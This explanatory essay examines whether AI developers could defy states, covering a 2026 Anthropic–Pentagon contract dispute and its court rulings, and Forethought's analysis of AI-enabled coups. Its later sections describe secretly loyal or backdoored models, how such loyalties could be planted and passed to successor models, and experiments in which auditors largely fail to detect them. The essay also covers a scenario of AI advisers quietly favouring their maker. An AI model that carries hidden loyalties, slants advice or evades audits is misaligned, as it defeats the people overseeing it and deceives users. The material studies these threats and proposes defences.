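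By 2025, Bremmer had come to fear a fusion of states and technology companies more than a contest between them. He writes in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that states have pushed back with export bans and industrial policy, while some technology leaders have moved from trying to escape the American state to trying to take it over. A company fused with the government would have even less need to defy it, because it could help decide what the government orders.

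### Four ways that companies and states affect each other

Singh and Reuel's framework covers cooperation as well as conflict between AI developers and states. Either side can strengthen or weaken the other, and Singh and Reuel give an example of each of the four combinations.

| What happens | Typical methods | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A company weakens a state | Resisting rules, moving abroad, spreading or enabling disinformation | Meta's platforms in the United States and Russia |
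| A state weakens a company | Fines, audits, export controls, limits on energy or compute | The European Union's digital laws and AI Act |
| A company strengthens a state | Surveillance, military tools, propaganda, better public services | DeepSeek in China |
| A state strengthens a company | Subsidies, looser rules, priority access to chips and energy | US policy in Trump's second term |

The Meta case involves two different events. During the 2016 US election, Russian agents used Facebook for a disinformation campaign. This may have weakened the American state, but Meta was not defying it. In Russia, Meta's platforms helped people share news that the government wanted to suppress, until the government banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. The state enforced the ban, and Meta lost access to the country.

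The European Union relies on fines of up to six per cent of a company's annual turnover. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, censors political subjects as the law requires, and the authorities have built its models into surveillance systems. In the United States, the Trump administration repealed safety rules and supported Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres.

None of these cases shows a company successfully defying a state's direct order. The framework is still useful because it shows that much corporate power comes from governments. An administration that gives a developer energy, chips and public contracts to beat a foreign competitor may be creating a dependence that a later administration regrets. Singh and Reuel admit that they do not measure changes in power, cannot always tell whether a company meant to weaken a state, and leave out how each side responds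 to the other's moves.

### The East India Company, Starlink and China

The best-known example of a company with the powers of a state is the British East India Company, which received its royal charter in 1600. Mukunda recounts in The Star that it minted coins, collected taxes and ran courts. Its army of about 260,000 men was roughly twice the size of Britain's, and the soldiers swore loyalty to the company rather than to the Crown. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned shares in the company or were paid by it.

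No AI developer has anything like the hard power of the East India Company, which had its own land, taxes and soldiers. But the company used that power against Indian rulers, not against Britain. Its directors, shareholders and charter were in London, where Parliament began to supervise it in 1773. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Britain nationalised the company and took over its lands and army.

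The analogy supports Walt in one respect, since the home government won in the end. But that took a century, and the people the company ruled suffered in the meantime. The company raised taxes during a famine in Bengal that killed at least a million people. A powerful developer might similarly obey Washington while dictating terms to a weaker country.

The East India Company also had a weakness that AI could remove, because it relied on soldiers who could rebel. The rebellion that gave Britain a reason to step in began when the company's own Indian soldiers turned their weapons on their officers, which an army of obedient machines would not have done.

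Musk's SpaceX is a more recent example of a company with power over a foreign state. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, SpaceX sent Ukraine terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, which helped keep the country online. Ukraine later asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships with naval drones. Musk refused because he feared escalation, and even the Pentagon could not change his mind, according to GZERO Media.

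Bremmer tells this story to support his own thesis, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ukraine made a request it had no legal means to enforce, and his account does not mention an order from Washington. Still, Ukraine had no other supplier that could do the job in time, so one man could veto a military operation by a country at war. A developer that supplied the model an army used to choose targets or defend its networks could have the same kind of veto, and might not have to announce that it was using it.

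China has shown that a determined government can make companies on its own territory obey. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares, shortly after its founder Jack Ma publicly criticised them. The following year they fined Alibaba, which he also co-founded, about $2.8 billion. Segal says there is little question that the Communist Party commands the country's technology companies, even if their interests sometimes differ from its own.

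But Chinese citizens did not gain the power that these companies lost. No court could restrain the government when it disciplined them, and by weakening a rival it removed one of the few limits on its own power. Democratic governments have many of the same physical means, but they must usually justify using them to a judge. This gives a developer more time to resist and more reason to accept the result.

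### What a developer still needs

A developer that refused an order would first have to keep its computers running. The government's fastest way to stop them would be to cut off their electricity, because data centres stop within hours if the power and fuel run out. Singh and Reuel cite a forecast that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than twice as much as now, and suggest that states could disconnect them from the grid or threaten to. A developer could build its own power stations, but these would need a gas pipeline or many square kilometres of solar panels, which the police could reach.

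A chip embargo would work more slowly. Chips already in a data centre can run for years, but the developer could not expand or replace failed parts, and competitors with newer chips would soon overtake it. To escape this pressure, it would need to control a supply chain that runs through Taiwan and the Netherlands, or have help from a state that does.

The government can also target the developer's staff and finances. It can arrest executives, cancel the visas of foreign engineers and order banks to freeze accounts. Customers could refuse to pay the developer what they owe, because no court would help a company that openly ignored court rulings. AI agents could replace many of the engineers, but people would still have to repair cooling systems and unload trucks until robots could do it.

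To defy the government openly and succeed, the developer would have to escape all of these pressures at about the same time, since the government needs only one that works. The developer might do this through the rapid industrial growth that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes, or by moving to a country that agreed to protect it, though it would then depend on that country's government instead.

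A developer may not need power stations or an army to defy a government that cannot do without its models. In the version of Corvane's case where air defence depends on the models, for example, the government may leave the data centre running for that reason. Governments can guard against this by paying for a second supplier, and also by keeping a copy of the weights and enough compute to run it without the developer's help.

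## What did the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute show about who prevails?

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded new terms for its use of Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic refused. Claude was then the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. The US government needed Claude, at least for a while, but it also had many ways to hurt Anthropic.

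### The contract and its two exclusions

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. In it, Judge Rita Lin sets out facts that neither side disputed. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon also made a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

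The military used Claude Gov, a version of Claude with looser rules than the public one. The rules allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in writing, and Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see what the military asked Claude to do.

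In autumn 2025, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

Amodei explained why in a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, so a promise to stay within the law would do little to protect people until the law caught up. His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human, was more limited. He thought they might one day be vital to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to power them. He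 said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to help improve their reliability.

Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. He offered several times to help the military move to another supplier if it preferred one.

### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted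 each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fulfil them before other orders. It might not have worked against Anthropic, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted it on different terms. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act normally let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, or an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have tried both arguments, but no court has had to rule on them because Hegseth never invoked the Act.

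The two threats would also have bound different parties. An order under the Defense Production Act would have required Anthropic itself to act, and if the company had lost in court and still refused, it would have been defying the state. A supply chain designation only restricts what buyers may purchase.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

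Within hours of the Pentagon dropping Anthropic, OpenAI said it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stratechery quotes. The deal seems to have included some safeguards, since Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

The two sides kept talking. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

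### What the law allowed

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of Title 10, because it feared that foreign spies or terrorists could plant malicious code in military networks. That statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" will do so. CTV News reported that no American company had publicly received such a designation before.

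| Instrument | What it permits | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchasing rules | The Pentagon chooses its suppliers | Nobody disputes this |
| Defense Production Act | The president can require companies to accept defence contracts and put them first | Hegseth threatened to use it but did not |
| Section 3252 | The secretary can exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems to stop sabotage by an "adversary" | A permanent injunction blocks the designation |
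| FASCSA | An agency can exclude a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts to stop sabotage or manipulation by "any person" | The designation is in force after an appeals court upheld it |
| Trump's order to all agencies | A president can direct agencies, but not to punish a company for its speech | Lin found it retaliatory and ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic | No statute permits it, as the government's lawyers conceded | Lin found it unlawful |

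### Two courts and one set of facts

Anthropic challenged the designations on 9 March in two courts because the statutes send such cases to different ones. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic filed another petition challenging that decision, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

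Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, was a heavy defeat for the government. Its case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that this was impossible, because the company cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. The government's lawyers stopped defending Michael's claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. They argued instead that the Pentagon could no longer trust a company so hostile in the press.

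Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, which violates the Fifth. She also found that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The officials' own behaviour counted against them. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential, Michael had almost agreed a new contract, and the White House was discussing cooperation on Mythos. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude whenever it liked.

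On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this statute does not require a malicious supplier, and that it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate when lives depended on it. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA required malicious intent as well.

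Both courts could be right about the law, because the statutes differ, but their views on motive are harder to reconcile. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation, and that its public advocacy had played no part. In his memo, however, Michael says the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose again when the company took the dispute to the press. This makes it hard to believe that publicity had no influence, although the refusal alone might have been enough to end the contract.

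The courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. The appeals court cited a government agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. Lin describes what appears to be the same case. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a military operation would break its terms of use. Lin found only that an unnamed executive had "questioned" a use of Claude to another contractor and had done nothing to stop it. Amodei later told the Pentagon he had no objection.

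The majority's worry about unreliable models was reasonable, but it applies beyond Anthropic, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and can train the next version differently. If that makes a supplier a security risk, the secretary could exclude almost any developer he disliked. Anthropic makes this argument in its request for a rehearing by the full court, writing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that agencies could now use FASCSA against domestic companies whose restrictions get in the government's way.

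On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No decision on the request was public by early December. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, and Lin's injunction still protects Anthropic from the broader measures.

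### Thompson's prediction

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, published "Anthropic and Alignment" a few days after Hegseth's order. He thought the order extreme and probably beyond Hegseth's legal authority. But he argued that something like it was bound to happen if AI became as powerful as Amodei expects. His argument has five steps:

1. Laws bind only those whom somebody can force to obey, so disputes over ultimate control come down to force.
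2. A few capabilities limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but it cannot safely bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
3. If AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, a company that controls it has a power base that could rival the US military.
4. Anthropic wants to keep the final say over how the military uses its models.
5. No state will tolerate an independent power of this kind that seeks to escape its control.

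Thompson concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

Thompson took the nuclear comparison from Amodei, who said in January that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Amodei was discussing which countries should have the technology, but Thompson can fairly ask what the comparison implies for a private company that has it. If a company had invented the atomic bomb and then tried to set conditions for the army, the government would have had every reason to break it up.

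However, the comparison with nuclear weapons fails in three respects. The owner of a nuclear bomb can threaten a city with it directly, while a model needs computers to run, and the police can switch those off. A country without nuclear weapons would need years to build one, whereas the developer with the best AI model has typically led its competitors for only weeks. Above all, the Pentagon already had its own copy of Claude, which Anthropic could not access. The company could withhold future versions but could not turn the current one against the army. All three differences would shrink if one developer pulled far ahead and the military relied on it for constant improvements.

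The fourth step is also weaker than it looks. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it replace Claude. Refusing to sell a product for two particular uses is very different from seeking independence from the state. Such a refusal gives the seller a say over military policy only if the buyer cannot get the product elsewhere.

North Korea raises a problem for the fifth step. The United States has unwillingly lived with North Korea's nuclear weapons for twenty years because removing them by force would be too dangerous. Thompson's example therefore supports the narrower claim that a state will not tolerate a rival while it can still prevent one without great danger. A government that believed this would act early, before the company was dangerous and before anyone could be sure it would be, because if it waited too long it might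 have to put up with the rival.

Thompson's argument is about what states will do, not whether they would be right to do it. He says he doesn't want the government to destroy Anthropic, and calls his reasoning "basic and brutal". The same reasoning would apply to a dictatorship, yet most people would admire a company that refused to help a dictator's secret police. If Thompson is right, Amodei has a practical reason to give way, but no moral duty to do so.

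Thompson also holds moral views. He distrusts Amodei's judgement and would rather leave these decisions to elected officials. He admits to "tremendous discomfort" about AI surveillance and thinks Congress should respond with new laws and stronger oversight.

By December neither of Thompson's two outcomes had happened. Anthropic had kept its exclusions, Amodei still ran it, and investors valued it at more than a trillion dollars. Thompson's argument could still be right, because he never claimed that its condition had been met and conceded that current models "obviously" do not rival the military. He also suggested that the dispute might be ending as it should, with the Pentagon replacing Claude. This third outcome remains possible as long as the Pentagon has an alternative to Claude.

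### Luckey's democratic argument

Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, makes a moral argument in a post that Thompson quotes. He asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. His answer does not depend on how powerful AI is, and it would also apply to a company that made radios.

Luckey's best point is that even simple-sounding restrictions need interpreting. A contract might allow autonomous systems only for defence, but somebody would have to decide what counts as autonomous, and whether protecting a ship during an attack is defensive. If the supplier has a say in those decisions, its executives, whom voters cannot remove, share command of the operation. For example, Michael said in a statement to the court that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception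 to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a general under attack would not want to wait for a company's permission.

Luckey sells weapons to the Pentagon, so he benefits when it buys from companies that accept its terms, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. The main gap in his argument is that it shows only who should decide what the military does, not that every company must help. For example, a doctor can accept that Parliament makes the law on executions and still refuse to give a lethal injection.

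### What a supplier may refuse

Even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump that supports the Pentagon, accepts that Anthropic could have walked away. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), its response to Lin's ruling, says that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". It objects to a supplier that stays in a critical role while reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what will work. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that if Claude does not meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

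The disagreement is over what the government may do beyond ending the contract. It has a plausible reason to go somewhat further. If the Pentagon stopped buying Claude but a contractor built battle-planning software on it, Anthropic's restrictions would still affect the military's use of that software. Michael made this point to CNBC on 20 November, in an interview reposted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), when he complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. This concern could justify excluding Claude from military products, but not stopping a shipbuilder from using Claude to write its payroll software, which Hegseth's original ban would have done.

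Luckey's appeal to elected leaders also counts against Hegseth, because voters elect Congress as well as the president, and Congress limited what a secretary may do to a supplier. It required him to consider milder measures and explain to its committees why they would not work. Lin found that Hegseth's letters to the committees contained only standard phrases and did not discuss alternatives. The appeals court also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps required by FASCSA, but decided that the omission had done no harm.

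A related weakness of "any lawful use" is that the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and surveillance programmes are often secret. Thompson himself recalls that the Pentagon's National Security Agency has interpreted its powers aggressively. A supplier's refusal may then be one of the few limits on the state, much as a soldier's is. Punishing the refusal weakens that limit at other companies too. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage experts from discussing catastrophic misuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in the appeals court, as did 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers.

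A chief executive's conscience is an unreliable safeguard, though. Amodei refused to help with mass surveillance, but another chief executive might refuse to help defend an ally, and voters could do nothing about either. Anthropic's refusal also didn't stop the Pentagon from doing anything, since OpenAI was ready to supply it. A company's refusal amounts to a veto only when the government has no other supplier.

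In November the America First Policy Institute also used Anthropic's frequent warnings about its own technology against it, citing them in a brief supporting the Pentagon (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). If developers learn that officials will use such warnings against them in court, they will be less willing to publish them.

### Bargaining power on each side

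The Pentagon depended on Claude, but only for a short time. Officials ordered its removal within 180 days, and the military used it in the war with Iran in the meantime. Michael told CNBC in November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". Anthropic's leverage over the military lasted about as long as the Pentagon needed to install a replacement. It would have lasted longer if OpenAI or another competitor had been a year behind Anthropic.

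The government's strongest measure was Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude in their data centres and also work for the Pentagon, and Thompson assumed the same of Nvidia. If these companies had taken the ban literally, they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the US military, and Anthropic could have lost the computers it relies on. The ban began to have an effect even without a legal basis. Before Lin stopped it in March, military contractors were already reviewing their use of Claude, and more than a hundred business customers had expressed doubts to Anthropic. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

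Anthropic was in a strong position partly because it could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year, or less than 2 per cent of the company's annualised revenue in late 2025. A developer that earned half its income from the military would have found it much harder to refuse. Officials also wanted Anthropic's new model, Mythos. In April, while the designation was still before the courts, the White House was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had started to use it. But two months later, a Commerce Department order took Mythos off the market for almost three weeks, which showed that having a valuable model gives a developer little protection.

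Anthropic survived mainly because a judge stopped the ban and the government obeyed her. In a country without independent courts, Hegseth's post alone might have ended the company, and its competitors would have learned that defying the government was dangerous. The dispute also doesn't show how a government would treat a developer that had no competitors, or one whose product the government needed to win a war.

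The dispute also does not show whether Anthropic would obey an order to drop its two exclusions. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act and won in court, Amodei would have had to supply Claude without its restrictions or break the law. Anthropic was never a rival power centre during the dispute, since it lost a customer and fought the designations only in court, where it is still seeking a rehearing of the case it lost.

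## Could a small group use AI to take over a government?

Anthropic and the Pentagon took their dispute to court, and the government obeyed a judge who ruled against it. People trying to seize the state would ignore judges, but so far they have needed many soldiers and officials willing to do the same. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in an April 2025 report for the research group Forethought that advanced AI could remove this need. They warn of AI-enabled coups, in which a small group, or even one person, illegitimately seizes power by using AI in place of human supporters.

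### Why plotters need other people

Even dictators depend on people who could refuse to cooperate, and the chance of refusal protects countries from coups. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too.

An officer who wants to shell the parliament has to find gunners who will fire. If machines did the gunners' job and obeyed only him, he wouldn't need gunners. A general strike against the new regime would also fail if machines could do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could later replace his accomplices with machines too. No system could do all this when Davidson and his co-authors published their report. Their argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design,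 strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They note that many researchers and executives thought such AI plausible within five or ten years.

A simple calculation shows why the number of participants matters. Suppose that a plot needs n people, that each has a probability p of refusing or exposing it, and that one such person is enough to stop it. If they all decide independently, then:

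chance that the plot survives = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each participant independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing the plot to fail, a plot with 200 participants survives about 2 per cent of the time. A plot with 34 participants survives about half the time, and one with 10 survives about 82 per cent of the time.

People join a coup partly because they expect others to join, so their decisions are not independent, and plotters try to make success look inevitable. Suppose nobody refuses in half of all plots because success looks certain, and each participant has a 4 per cent chance of refusing in the other half. The average chance of refusal is still 2 per cent, but a plot with 200 participants now survives about half the time. Plotters also choose people they trust, and one private's refusal seldom stops an army. The calculation therefore overstates how much the need for many participants protects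 a government, although a plotter who needs nobody's help still avoids the risk of refusal.

Copies of one AI model are even less independent of one another than soldiers are, since they will probably all refuse or all help. An AI's refusal is also a weaker safeguard, because the plotter can rephrase the request and try again, whereas a soldier who refuses may go to a journalist.

### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and private access

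Forethought identifies three things that would make such a coup more likely: AI openly loyal to one leader, AI secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to very powerful AI. The table shows how each could help the people best placed to use it. The entry on military officials and secret loyalty is an inference from Forethought's argument.

| | AI openly loyal to one leader | AI secretly loyal to someone | Exclusive access to powerful AI |
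|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Could replace staff with agents that obey only them | Best placed, because they control how models are trained | Could demand unmonitored use of their company's best models |
| Heads of state | Could insist that military and government systems put their orders first | Could have a developer or a national AI project build it in | Could claim it on grounds of national security |
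| Military officials | Could command automated units if the rules give one officer too much authority | Would probably need an accomplice at a developer | Could be among the few people cleared to use the strongest cyber tools |

Military AI could become openly loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces, so he has a legitimate reason to ask that military AI follow his orders. In one of Forethought's examples, officials rush to buy robot soldiers because they fear a foreign rival. They train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but give no clear guidance on which comes first. Years later, if a president orders the robots to close the legislature, that lack of guidance could affect whether they obey.

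To prevent this, an army would need machines that sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists it is legal. The Pentagon excluded Claude, and the appeals court upheld the exclusion partly because the model might refuse to cooperate, which suggests that the military would not welcome such machines. Refusing an order could stop a coup, but it could also lose a battle. In a constitutional crisis, with each side calling the other's orders unlawful, a machine might be unable to tell which of these its refusal would do.

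Secret loyalties are harder to guard against because nobody gets the chance to object. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that someone must have caused this deliberately. It discusses a July 2025 incident in which xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, though a real one might look much the same to a user.

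Forethought worries most about company executives. An executive whose AI agents did all the research could tell them to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and those models could build the same loyalty into their successors. A defence ministry might test the finished product thoroughly and still miss the loyalty, which could have been introduced years earlier.

In 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might talk. This protection is getting weaker. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Claude now writes more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its own systems. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Senior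 staff still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. But there are fewer potential witnesses when people approve a product and hardly see how agents made it than when people do the work themselves.

Exclusive access to advanced AI would help a plotter even if the army had no AI. Forethought expects fewer organisations to develop frontier AI, because costs are rising and governments may merge competing projects for security reasons. Leaders of those organisations could keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves, perhaps sincerely hoping to prevent misuse. They could then use AI to plan how to gain power, with an advantage their opponents could not match or even measure.

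Each of these advantages makes the others easier to obtain. AI agents that openly obey a chief executive could make other AI systems secretly loyal to him. A secretly loyal AI adviser could give excellent advice to the person it serves and slightly worse advice to his opponents, and neither the opponents nor the auditors would see what it was withholding.

### Taking over without tanks

An elected leader might not need a coup by robot soldiers, the most dramatic of Forethought's scenarios, to take over a government. He could use cheap AI labour to enforce the law selectively against his critics. He could also use software to replace officials whose job is to restrain him, such as electoral commission staff, who might otherwise leak information or resign. Political scientists call the gradual removal of limits on a leader's power backsliding, and it can end with the leader dissolving the legislature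 because nobody is left to stop him.

Ball fears a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes. Such a state might resemble governments funded by oil revenue, which Forethought notes are often less accountable to their people.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers addressing global problems, treats seizures of power as one of three ways AI could concentrate power, alongside extreme wealth and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening. Its fictional scenario begins in 2029, when a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government responds by merging all American AI development into Project Fortress, under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis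 and AI advisers.

By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its competitor Paradox that would give the combined company 60 per cent of the country's AI compute. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would let China overtake the United States and cause an economic collapse, so the proposal fails. All the council's systems run on Apex technology and subtly favour Apex, but less advanced models cannot detect this. Citizens who ask their own AI assistants about the merger hear persuasive arguments in its favour. By 2035 the executives could openly take over the council, but they do not need to because they already get the decisions they want.

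The scenario shows how a plot could succeed without any single event that would make someone call out the army. It also depends on many things going wrong at once. The US economy triples, which would take growth of about 20 per cent a year if spread over the full six years. More importantly, nobody outside the two companies has a model good enough to check the council's forecasts. A single independent or foreign developer with such a model could have told the president that the forecasts were slanted. The decisive mistake is therefore the government's early and fairly ordinary decision to let the company it is supposed to oversee supply the tools for overseeing it.

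### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with secret loyalties. They trained small open-weight models of three sizes to favour one politician by encouraging certain users to take extreme and harmful actions, and otherwise to behave like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of conversations meant to trigger it, compared with at most one in 40 similar conversations without the trigger conditions and at most one in 100 conversations about a different politician.

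Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty by questioning the models and studying their answers. The auditor found nothing with a fixed set of tests when told only that models can have hidden goals, or when told what kind of situation triggered the loyalty. Once the auditor knew which politician the model served, the best method worked in 17 per cent of attempts on the most easily caught model, and most methods did worse. Without that knowledge, an automated auditing agent that held its own conversations with the models did no better than the fixed tests.

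In principle an auditor could test every possible master with every possible trigger. With 100 of each and 20 conversations per pair, that makes 200,000 conversations. A large developer could probably afford to run them, but they would be useless if the true master or trigger were missing from the list. The tests can also raise false alarms. When the auditor knew everything and used very leading prompts, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before anyone had trained it to be loyal.

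Screening the training data worked better. Another AI model read samples of the data and rated how worrying each conversation was. Of the conversations it rated most worrying, five of seven came from the planted material. That fell to three of five and then one of three as Lamerton and Roger made the planted material rarer. These counts are small, and they don't measure how much planted material the screening missed. A chief executive who controlled the training data could also keep it from the auditors.

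The experiment may be too pessimistic about auditing, because Lamerton and Roger did not look inside the models. They cite earlier work that detected other kinds of hidden behaviour using fairly simple measurements of a model's internal activity. The experiment may also be too optimistic in another respect. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* notes that research has covered only some of the possible kinds of loyalty, which differ in how often they are active and how freely the model chooses its actions. A model that favours a politician in particular conversations falls far short of one that plans for years on a master's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that current models lack the intelligence and awareness for such scheming but may gain them soon.

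They also consider every main type of defence badly underdeveloped, from securing the computers used in training to monitoring models in use. Someone who can corrupt a model may also be able to corrupt the AI system that monitors it, so *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments get their testing tools from a different source than the systems they test. According to the ICML paper, defenders have one advantage. A secretly loyal model has to serve somebody in particular, so investigators can ask who would benefit, which they cannot do when a model develops a strange goal by accident.

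### Rules that a leader cannot quietly remove

Forethought's safeguards are meant to restore some of the protection that would be lost if AI replaced soldiers and other people who could refuse to join a coup. Developers would train models to obey the law and to refuse any request to plant a secret loyalty. They would divide the training of each model among several teams, and security rules would apply to the chief executive as well as junior staff. Outside auditors would examine the training data and the model's internals. If somebody asked an AI system for help with a coup, it would refuse and alert several independent people.

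The main rule for governments is that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Using a large group of machines could require approval from several officers, or each group could answer to a different officer. Armies would buy from several suppliers whose systems were not all based on one developer's models, and would install an off-switch that works even if the AI does not cooperate. Forethought also suggests a possible ban on autonomous weapons firing at a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

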